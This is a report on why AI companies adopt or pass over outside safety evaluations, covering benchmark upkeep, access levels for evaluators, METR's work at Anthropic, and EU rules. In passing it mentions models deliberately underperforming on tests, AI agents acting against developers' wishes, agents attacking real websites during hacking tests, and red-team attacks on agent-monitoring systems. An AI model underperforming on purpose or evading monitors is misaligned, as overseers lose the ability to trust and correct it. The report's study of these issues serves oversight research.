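Updating a test may be the most demanding kind of help, because someone has to keep doing it after the test becomes popular. SWE-bench's authors have mostly moved on to new benchmarks. The news page on SWE-bench's site lists ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models build software from scratch. Others have to handle the old benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark flawed and reports scores on the 484 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own systems.

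### Harmony Intelligence

SecureBio offers developers a set of tests it has already built. Harmony Intelligence, a company with four research engineers, works more like a consultancy. Its chief executive said in *Third-Party Evals*, a short talk about the company's first year, that it had worked with two top AI companies, a major government and a research funder. Most of these projects measured how well a model could hack or act autonomously.

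The chief executive credited this partly to choosing tests that could change someone's mind. In the company's experience, many evaluations produce a worrying result that people then dismiss as unimportant. Harmony also spends a lot of time with its partners checking that each evaluation measures what it should, and it measures human performance so that the partners can see what the model adds.

Much of the work was ordinary software engineering, such as starting virtual machines and clearing them between runs. The company also asked its partners about their constraints and was willing to deliver a smaller project when the ideal one wasn't possible. Academic groups could benefit from the same approach, since they might otherwise spend a year on a thorough test that no company has time to run.

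The talk names no developers and describes no projects that fell through, so we can't tell whether Harmony's approach works better than another. Harmony's chief executive also complained that evaluations are still voluntary, which leaves AI companies with little reason to prioritize them. This suggests that good service alone isn't enough to persuade companies.

### Whether documentation can replace personal help

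A small team can't advise every developer about every new model, so it makes sense to write down as much advice as possible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Two of its authors work at SecureBio and two at METR. The standard covers much of what an evaluator would ask in person, such as how the company prompted the model and graded its answers, and how experts performed.

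The comparison of three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard found large gaps. None of the reports gave an example question, described the elicitation fully, or stated what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. The reports came out before the standard, so they don't show whether a checklist works. But they suggest that publishing relevant information doesn't always lead companies to include it in their reports. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out expert scores for the virology test, although SecureBio had published them about two months earlier. Google may have left them out because its version of the test had slightly different questions and an easier format.

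In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale, building a public tool that combines information about 635 benchmarks with more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had documentation for only three of the 28 recommended fields (10.7%).

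These figures partly reflect how the tool collects data. Its main source of benchmark descriptions covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and much of what the tool lists as missing might be in the original papers. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside group had reported a score, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. Outsiders may be more likely to publish results in a format that the tool can read.

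Reuel and colleagues note that developers and researchers have rarely adopted earlier documentation forms, because filling them in takes time and repeats work. Their tool fills in most fields automatically, which can help people find published information but can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

Both studies are mainly about what readers can learn from published results. Nobody seems to have measured how well authors' instructions help a developer's engineers, though that would better show whether documentation can replace support. The cases above suggest that documentation can replace some support. A clear instruction to use the harder format would have prevented the confusing o3 result if OpenAI had received it in time. But no manual written in 2025 could have described how GPT-5.5 would refuse a task and then partly complete it.

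### Whether help leads companies to adopt a test

SecureBio's tests are widely used and SecureBio gives companies a lot of help, but the help may not have caused the adoption. A company usually asks for support with a test it already wants. The order of events in four cases suggests that interest often came before the help.

| Test | What the authors contributed | What the developer did | Signs of earlier interest |
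|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert scores and recommended settings | OpenAI ran it and set a warning level | OpenAI used an early version before publication |
| SWE-bench Verified | Work on the harness and the new release | OpenAI organised the review of 1,699 tasks | OpenAI wanted it for its risk framework |
| ProtocolQA | The original questions | OpenAI rewrote 108 questions and tested 19 scientists | OpenAI put in this work itself |
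| BBQ | The original questions | Anthropic spent a week building a working version | Anthropic put in this work itself |

ProtocolQA, the part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols, is the most useful comparison with the virology test. The original questions were multiple-choice. OpenAI turned them into harder short-answer questions and recruited scientists with PhDs to provide a baseline, so it did for itself what SecureBio had done for the virology test. FutureHouse may have advised OpenAI privately, but OpenAI was clearly willing to do much of the work. Of the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help novices, its version of ProtocolQA is the only one on which Astra stayed below the warning level.

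A large developer that badly wants to run a test can therefore do so without the authors' help. Their help probably matters more when a company is only mildly interested or lacks the expertise. OpenAI could hire 19 scientists, but a smaller developer that couldn't do the same might skip the test.

Authors' support may also have more effect on how well a company uses a test than on whether it uses the test at all. OpenAI was already running the virology test in 2025, but in a format that hid the difference between two models. It now follows SecureBio's preferred settings and bases its warning level on SecureBio's experts. Counting only which companies report a test would miss this improvement.

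A company may drop a test even when it works closely with the group that made it. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's DNA-screening evaluation but still uses SecureBio's other tests.

An experiment could help show whether developers adopt a test because they received help with it or because they were already interested in it. Suppose a funder has 40 new safety tests of similar quality and pays an engineer to help developers with 20 of them, chosen at random. If developers adopted five of the supported tests and one of the others, that would be only weak evidence that the help worked, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if the help made no difference. The funder would need more tests or a bigger effect, and developers would have to disclose which tests they had tried.

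## What outside teams need to test a model before release

An outside team might offer to run its own hacking test, the imaginary GridBreak, on a model that the company hasn't released. The company then doesn't have to install any code, but it has to let outsiders use a product it may not have announced. Its staff must set up accounts, keep the model running, decide what to tell the team and trust it not to repeat what it learns, all in the busy weeks before a release.

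### Costs on both sides

METR's early work with Anthropic ran into mundane problems. Anthropic said the collaboration required significant science and engineering support from its own staff. Someone involved recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models at the time, which made it hard to keep the test model online with the right access controls. Both organisations were also growing quickly, and their points of contact kept changing.

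Giving outside teams access also risks misuse and leaked secrets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack, and that one who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. They think leaks are unlikely, and they recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of which files each visitor opened. The company still has to set these up, and the staff who know how may not have the time.

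Evaluators have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. In February, METR (2026) described a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it. They refer to it by a codename and can't freely ask other colleagues for help when they get stuck.

Outside teams also have to protect their computers. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A company might reasonably wonder whether three university researchers could protect their systems as well as METR.

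Time is often the scarcest resource. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose the GridBreak team gets five working days. They spend Monday connecting their harness to the model and Tuesday running the 120 tasks. On Wednesday, they read the transcripts and find that the model failed 30 tasks because a scanning program was missing. They install it and rerun those tasks on Thursday, which leaves Friday to write the report and no time to write new tasks or find out whether better prompting would help. If the company sends an updated model on Thursday morning, they must either start again or report on a version that nobody will use.

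A longer visit would solve most of these problems, but it could delay the release, and company staff would have to supervise it. The model would also be more likely to change during the visit, since developers often keep updating a model until shortly before release.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have no shared terms for what outsiders get to see, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the level below it.

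| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can find | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off, including on versions that haven't learned to refuse | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in its training data, and how its safeguards work | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities | Hosting several versions of the model for outsiders |
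| AL2 | Retrain the model on their own data, and see how likely it was to choose each word | How the company ran its own tests and which settings the model uses | Abilities that prompting doesn't bring out, and gaps in the safeguards | Evaluators might work out the model's size and design |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Details of the training data and full reports of the company's own tests | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance | The greatest risk of theft, and a longer visit to supervise |

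AL2 makes rare behaviour much easier to find. Suppose a model would pick a dangerous option on a multiple-choice question once in every 1,000 attempts. With AL1, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. With AL2, she can read the 0.1% probability from a single attempt. This works less well if the model reasons at length before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning.

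Retraining can help show whether a model does badly on a task because its safety training discourages it from trying. If the model does well after a little extra training on similar tasks, it probably had most of the ability already, and an attacker who got hold of the model could bring that ability out too.

With AL3 access, evaluators can examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Activations may show that a model is failing a test on purpose when its answers alone might not. The evidence for this comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such methods on a company's closed model.

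They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit an even larger jump in capability, when the decision to release depends on the results. They think companies can clearly provide AL2 and that doing so is unlikely to create significant security risks. But they also cite research in which outsiders used word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, so a cautious company may disagree about the risk.

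The time requirements for the levels are also confusing. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with AL1 have too little time to design their own tests, yet they give them at least 20 business days, the same minimum as for AL2. Evaluators often get only about a week, which is less than even AL1 requires. But Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, and companies may have given some evaluators more than anyone has reported.

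### Independent tests, reviews and expert opinions

The access outside teams need depends on what a company asks them to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes between independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone on long tasks. OpenAI shared some of its results with evaluators and let those testing hacking and biology use the model with and without its safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's reasoning, which helped them look for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance.

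In a methodology review, outsiders judge the company's tests. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the computers and skills to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, including METR, and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final retraining process in response, and published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

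The gpt-oss reviewers influenced a safety test even though OpenAI adopted none of their own tests. For some eval authors, this kind of influence may be more realistic than persuading a company to run their code. The company also keeps control of what reviewers see.

OpenAI invites specialists to probe its models with their own scenarios. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts used versions that would answer any request, and scored how much the answers would help someone like themselves and how much they would help a novice. This takes little preparation because the experts don't need a harness or a dataset. However, the experts had to guess what a novice could do with the answers, and specialists may forget how hard they once found the basic steps.

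The Frontier Model Forum has published an account of how its member companies use outside assessors. The account mostly describes what members do or are considering and doesn't set standards. The forum recommends matching the assessors' work to the risk. If a model is far from a dangerous level of ability, it may be enough for outsiders to check selected parts of the company's assessment. For a model near that level, the forum suggests adding tests that the outsiders design themselves.

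The forum considers it most useful to repeat a test when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. If a company's warning level for GridBreak was 40 tasks and its model solved 37, an outside team might get 41 on a second run, because models don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. To repeat the test properly, the team would need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the forum admits are often difficult to provide. A methodology review mainly requires documents, but reviewers who only read about a method can't see mistakes in how staff carried it out.

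The forum also advises companies to check an assessor's security before granting access and to share only the information necessary. Charnock and colleagues want companies to share more, partly because outsiders can then notice what the company's staff overlooked. Companies will find it hard to decide in advance which information outsiders need for that. For example, if the GridBreak team doesn't know that the company tested an earlier version with better tools, it can't ask for the results.

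### METR's growing access

METR had little access to unreleased models when Stein-Perlman wrote about outside evaluators in 2024. In a forum exchange about its role, METR acknowledged that this was partly because it had too few people to promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice. But it thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for work that would take little of METR's time. One of its suggestions was to place a METR employee inside a company to observe.

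Companies have since allowed much more than that. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

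On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Charnock and colleagues' access levels don't describe this arrangement well, because they cover access to a model and METR's team is studying a whole company.

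METR can also afford more staff now. In August 2026, it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. Few academic groups could match its budget, security or contacts. GridBreak would probably do better to offer its tasks to METR or the UK institute, which could run them the next time a company invites either of them to test a model.

METR's longest recent project at Anthropic looked at the company's research rather than any one model, to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time, judging by figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

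METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The team's access gave it information that outsiders couldn't have learned from Anthropic's publications. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the real figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

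The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed that threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

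These redactions make the estimate hard to check. Depending on how METR analysed the test scores, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. To understand why METR settled on about two, readers would need to see what else it took into account. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

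Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give competitors a roadmap, increasing the risk METR is worried about. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets, and only people who have seen the removed evidence can judge how much of it was dangerous to share.

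Redactions seem to depend heavily on the subject. METR also studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Competitors probably have less to gain from knowing how a company supervises its agents than from knowing how it trains models faster.

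### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and they can stop inviting one whose reports they dislike. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model, or to be paid for testing it, has a reason to soften its conclusions. Even an evaluator funded by donations can have a conflict of interest. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for wider use of evaluations.

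METR has criticised a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic expanded METR's access. This is encouraging, but METR is well known, and dropping it after a critical report would have looked bad. A less prominent evaluator may worry more about losing access, and we can't count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to publish.

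Separate funding removes some of the pressure on evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses significant free computing credit from developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract. Under Anthropic's stricter criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Read literally, the operational condition would exclude everyone who tests unreleased models, because only the developer can provide them.

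Leicht would make evaluators ordinary businesses, less driven by a mission, and have governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry hire them. The developer would then no longer choose who tests its models. But these customers would have to raise the money, and they would still need the developer's cooperation to test anything before release.

Publication rights matter as much as money, since an honest report does little good if nobody can read it. OpenAI requires assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and get its written approval before they publish. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual mistakes, but the contract excerpts it has released don't limit its reasons for refusing. They also treat the outputs of any unreleased version as confidential, so assessors who tested an earlier version than the one released may still need approval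 after launch.

Under METR's new arrangement with Anthropic, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the November assessment, so the heavy redactions in that report don't show how the new terms will work.

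Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and most evaluators still have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which currently includes SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. When an evaluator uses a right to object, readers learn that evidence is missing but not whether it would have changed their minds.

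Professional standards could make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, and that people wait before moving between jobs at AI companies and auditors. An accreditation programme would identify qualified auditors, and a separate body could revoke the accreditation of bad ones. The model is the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies. Those organisations might gain business from the proposal, but its rules would also restrict them.

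Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. METR similarly thought that its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI would not have held up against a developer trying to game the process. Rules about money and job changes address an auditor's motives, but they don't help an honest auditor who has seen only what the company chose to show.

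Researchers may also need protection from the companies they study. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would shield people who test models in good faith and follow established practices. This would help most with public models, which outsiders can test without an invitation, mainly risking a lawsuit or a closed account. A company could still refuse to give the same researcher access to its next model before release.

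## Why companies pass over evaluations they could run

A company can see no reason to use a test even when it knows about the test, is able to run it and has the authors ready to help. The most direct evidence comes from two small interview studies, one with people who use benchmarks and one with people who write them. Neither focused on the teams that decide whether a leading model is safe to release.

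### People who use benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. They included software engineers, PhD students, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

To interpret the interviews, the researchers used a theory of how people come to accept new technology at work. The theory has four conditions.

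| Condition | What it means for a benchmark | What the interviews suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Effort expectancy | People expect it to be easy to use | Generally met |
| Facilitating conditions | Software and other infrastructure support its use | Generally met |
| Social influence | People think that others who matter want them to use it | Met |
| Performance expectancy | People expect the results to help them do their jobs | Not met in product and policy work |

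Effort expectancy is close to how easy an evaluation is to run, and facilitating conditions overlap with hands-on support. The theory has no counterpart to discoverability, because it starts with people who already know about the technology. On this reading, benchmark authors had already done much of what they could to make benchmarks usable, but people in product and policy jobs still didn't trust the scores enough to base important decisions on them.

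One software developer had seen colleagues make small code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of one. A low score often mattered more than a high one, since it could prompt a search for mistakes or even end a project, while a high score only led to more testing. Academic researchers, by contrast, could often publish a paper just by beating the previous best score.

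Benchmarks seem to matter somewhat more than the software developer's remark implies. In the appendix, Hardy and colleagues report tagging 10 passages in which a benchmark result led directly to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one, and only 2 in which it had no influence. One talkative participant could account for several of these passages, and many of the decisions may have been minor.

The finding that benchmarks are easy to use probably doesn't apply to most safety tests. Participants named popular benchmarks such as MMLU, which many software packages can run, but most of the safety benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues checked had no code that worked as published. Companies could pass over an obscure safety test both because it is hard to run and because it isn't useful enough to them.

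### People who write benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their specialties included bias, toxicity, mental health and human well-being.

The participants from industry, who had written safety benchmarks themselves, said that their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions, but that they didn't use published benchmarks for this. They relied on red teaming, logs of users' conversations and user feedback, and they kept adapting these methods as the product changed.

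The participants were also unsure whether anyone else used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any developer or startup had adopted it. Even the two who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients had no feedback about wider use.

Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The participant who used Hugging Face had intended to keep improving the benchmark, but lost the incentive because there was no sign that people were using it. The mental health researcher needed new data that was hard to get. The only one who updated regularly assumed that models would soon learn any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

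A lack of feedback can make a test harder to adopt. Suppose a company runs GridBreak, the imaginary hacking test, and finds it useful but doesn't tell the authors. They conclude that nobody cares and stop fixing bugs. When the code breaks, the company has to maintain its own copy or give up on the test. A short email from the company might have kept the authors interested.

Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't show how often this happens or represent the safety teams at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies' system cards show that they use outside tests for biological weapons and hacking, and none of the five people listed either area as a focus.

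### When no decision depends on the score

UK AISI advises evaluators to be clear about which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. A test can measure something real without meeting these criteria.

For example, suppose the company would add expensive safeguards if it thought there was at least a 20% chance that its model could help criminals attack a power grid. Before running GridBreak, staff put the chance at 5%. GridBreak gives an alarming score to 80% of dangerous models, but also to 20% of harmless ones, because its simulated network has no defenders. An alarming score would raise the staff's estimate to about 17%:

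(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The staff would be more worried, but the company would do the same thing whatever the score. If the test included realistic defenders and had a false alarm rate of 5%, an alarming score would raise the estimate to about 46%, and the company would add the safeguards. Two independent tests as weak as the original would have the same effect if both gave alarming scores, so a weak test may be worth running alongside others.

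Now suppose the company has added the safeguards, and a few models later its staff put the chance of danger at 90%. A reassuring score on the improved GridBreak would lower this only to about 65%. The company would still keep the safeguards, so the test could no longer change its decision as it once might have. Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos 5.1 because it had already applied its safeguards against known biological weapons.

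This calculation leaves out other reasons to run a test, such as tracking progress or finding out which safeguards a model needs. It also assumes the company has a clear threshold. One benchmark author whom Li and colleagues interviewed complained that a bad score on a safety benchmark has no clear consequences.

Scores are also easy to dismiss when people disagree about the right answers. The mental health researcher found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and he needed several rounds of labelling and group discussions to get consistent judgements. Another participant pointed out that stereotypes differ between regions. A company that does badly on such a test can argue that it has a different view of what is harmful.

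Even when the answers are clear, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. An engineer in the study by Hardy and colleagues gave the example of models that score 70–80% on a legal benchmark. That may be too low to rely on, but it is impressive if human lawyers score 60%.

Doubts about usefulness extend to evaluations of frontier models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators said that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. A safety team that shares this view may prefer to spend its time on monitoring or safeguards rather than on another outside benchmark.

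### When models have outgrown the test

The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, describes an analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks, half of which were saturated. The main factors were a benchmark's age and number of questions. Keeping the questions private or asking for open-ended answers did not reliably prevent saturation. Private questions can reduce contamination, but they don't stop models from becoming more capable.

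The number of questions matters because small tests stop separating good models sooner. If two models both score around 90% on 100 questions, the gap between them has to be about eight percentage points before it is unlikely to be chance. A perfect model would be only ten points ahead, so the test has almost nothing left to measure. With 1,000 questions, a gap of about 2.6 points is enough. (A paired comparison would reduce both figures.)

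Three of the five authors interviewed by Li and colleagues called saturation a common reason for retiring a benchmark. But companies don't always retire a saturated benchmark promptly, as their continued use of LAB-Bench and WMDP shows. An old test takes little effort to keep running once it works, and it allows comparisons with earlier models. A company has much less reason to start using a test that its model already passes, so saturation may discourage companies from adopting a test more than it leads them to drop one they already use.

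Safety teams can also use some saturated tests to detect a decline. If every recent model refuses 99% of requests for help with a crime, the test no longer shows which is safest, but a drop to 90% after an update would still be worth investigating.

### When an in-house test fits better

A research scientist who developed benchmarks for safety features told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarks didn't suit his company because it defined safety by its own policy. For example, a company might let its chatbot discuss drug doses with adults. A public benchmark that counts every such answer as harmful would give the chatbot a bad score for following that company's policy.

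The same scientist said his team rarely reports a single number, because improving one aspect of a model often makes another worse. Developers at his company found this frustrating and wanted a single score they could work to improve. Wei recommends a single headline number, which may help a test become popular but can hide the trade-offs a safety team has to make.

Companies can also keep their own test questions secret. An engineer in the study said his company doesn't release its datasets and makes sure the providers of the models it tests won't keep the data or train on it. A company has no such control over a public outside test.

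Access to real conversations may be the biggest advantage of in-house tests. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a new model writes the next turn of an earlier recorded conversation. This can often replace a simulated environment at a lower cost. The method also gave useful predictions with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so outside authors could try something similar, although the public conversations may not resemble those of a particular company's users.

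Some companies use neither public benchmarks nor their own. The chief technology officer of one company told Hardy and colleagues that it checked its models by hand, because improvements could be too subtle for an automated test to detect.

Outsiders usually can't check in-house tests, which is a serious weakness. Staff who build both a model and its tests may also overlook the same problem in both. In-house tests are a poor substitute for external ones when the company lacks the expertise to write them. This need for expertise probably helps explain why OpenAI tests for everyday harms with its own data, while Anthropic relies on outside specialists for biological weapons. An author who wants a developer to adopt a test may do better with a subject that the developer's staff don't know well.

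### When a bad score would embarrass the company

Companies have an obvious reason to avoid tests that make them look bad, but there is little evidence that they do. A venture capitalist interviewed by Hardy and colleagues compared public benchmarking to propaganda. An author interviewed by Li and colleagues thought that corporations often develop safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that the companies selling AI also play a key part in designing and promoting evaluations, which serve as both marketing and tools of governance. None of this shows that a company ran a test and withheld the result because it was unfavorable.

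If companies pass over evaluations partly to avoid embarrassment, we should expect them to be more reluctant to adopt tests of bias, toxicity or manipulation than tests of hacking. A high hacking score is alarming, but it also shows that the model is capable, while a high score for social bias has no such benefit. Several companies do publish results on the bias test BBQ, so the reluctance can't be overwhelming, though they may be willing to publish because their models do well on it.

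Companies may also prefer tests they can run themselves, because they then decide who sees the score. They have less control with an outside evaluator, although Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the prospect of future access can influence what evaluators report.

Outsiders could detect buried results if companies published their test plans before seeing any scores. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes the PrepEval Protocol, a checklist that encourages evaluators to do this. If a company had listed GridBreak in March and left it out of its system card in June, readers could at least ask why.

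### What makes companies want an outside test

Companies' own safety frameworks create steady demand for tests of particular dangers. In its original Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. Under a commitment like this, staff need a hacking test by a certain date, but the commitment doesn't specify whose. They may write their own or look for an outside one, as OpenAI did when it wanted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework. Evaluation authors can read these frameworks to learn which risks companies have promised to measure.

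Customers and competitors also create demand for benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues tagged four passages in which someone used a benchmark because a customer had asked for it. A PhD student said that people use MMLU and similar tests because everyone else does. The software developer who had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark thought that many of MMLU's questions were irrelevant or wrong. Social pressure can evidently keep a test in use even when people don't respect it, and it may have helped Humanity's Last Exam stay in use despite criticism of its answers.

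Political pressure grew in 2026, after AI agents attacked business and government websites while being tested on their hacking ability. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the chief executives of leading AI companies then committed to evaluations by independent auditors. NPR reported that in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and because it concerns the companies' safety practices, a company could keep it without having an auditor run a new test on a model.

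In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists call on every frontier company to embed several outside organisations with different expertise. They also ask companies to let these organisations publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. These demands mainly benefit established evaluators such as METR, not authors who have only a dataset to offer.

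### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. An optional Code of Practice describes one way to comply, but companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

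Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

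The first exception could increase the use of benchmarks. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that whether a model counts as "similarly safe" depends partly on whether it performs comparably on benchmarks. A company that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to run the same tests on both models. It would probably favour established tests, since it needs a score for the older model too.

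The second exception depends on how many qualified evaluators are available. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. If only a handful of organisations qualify and all are busy, a company can more plausibly say it couldn't find an evaluator. Training more evaluators would make this excuse harder to use.

Under the Code, evaluators also get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. But the Code requires an outside evaluation of the model without requiring any particular outside test. A company could comply by inviting METR, which could use its own tasks instead of GridBreak.

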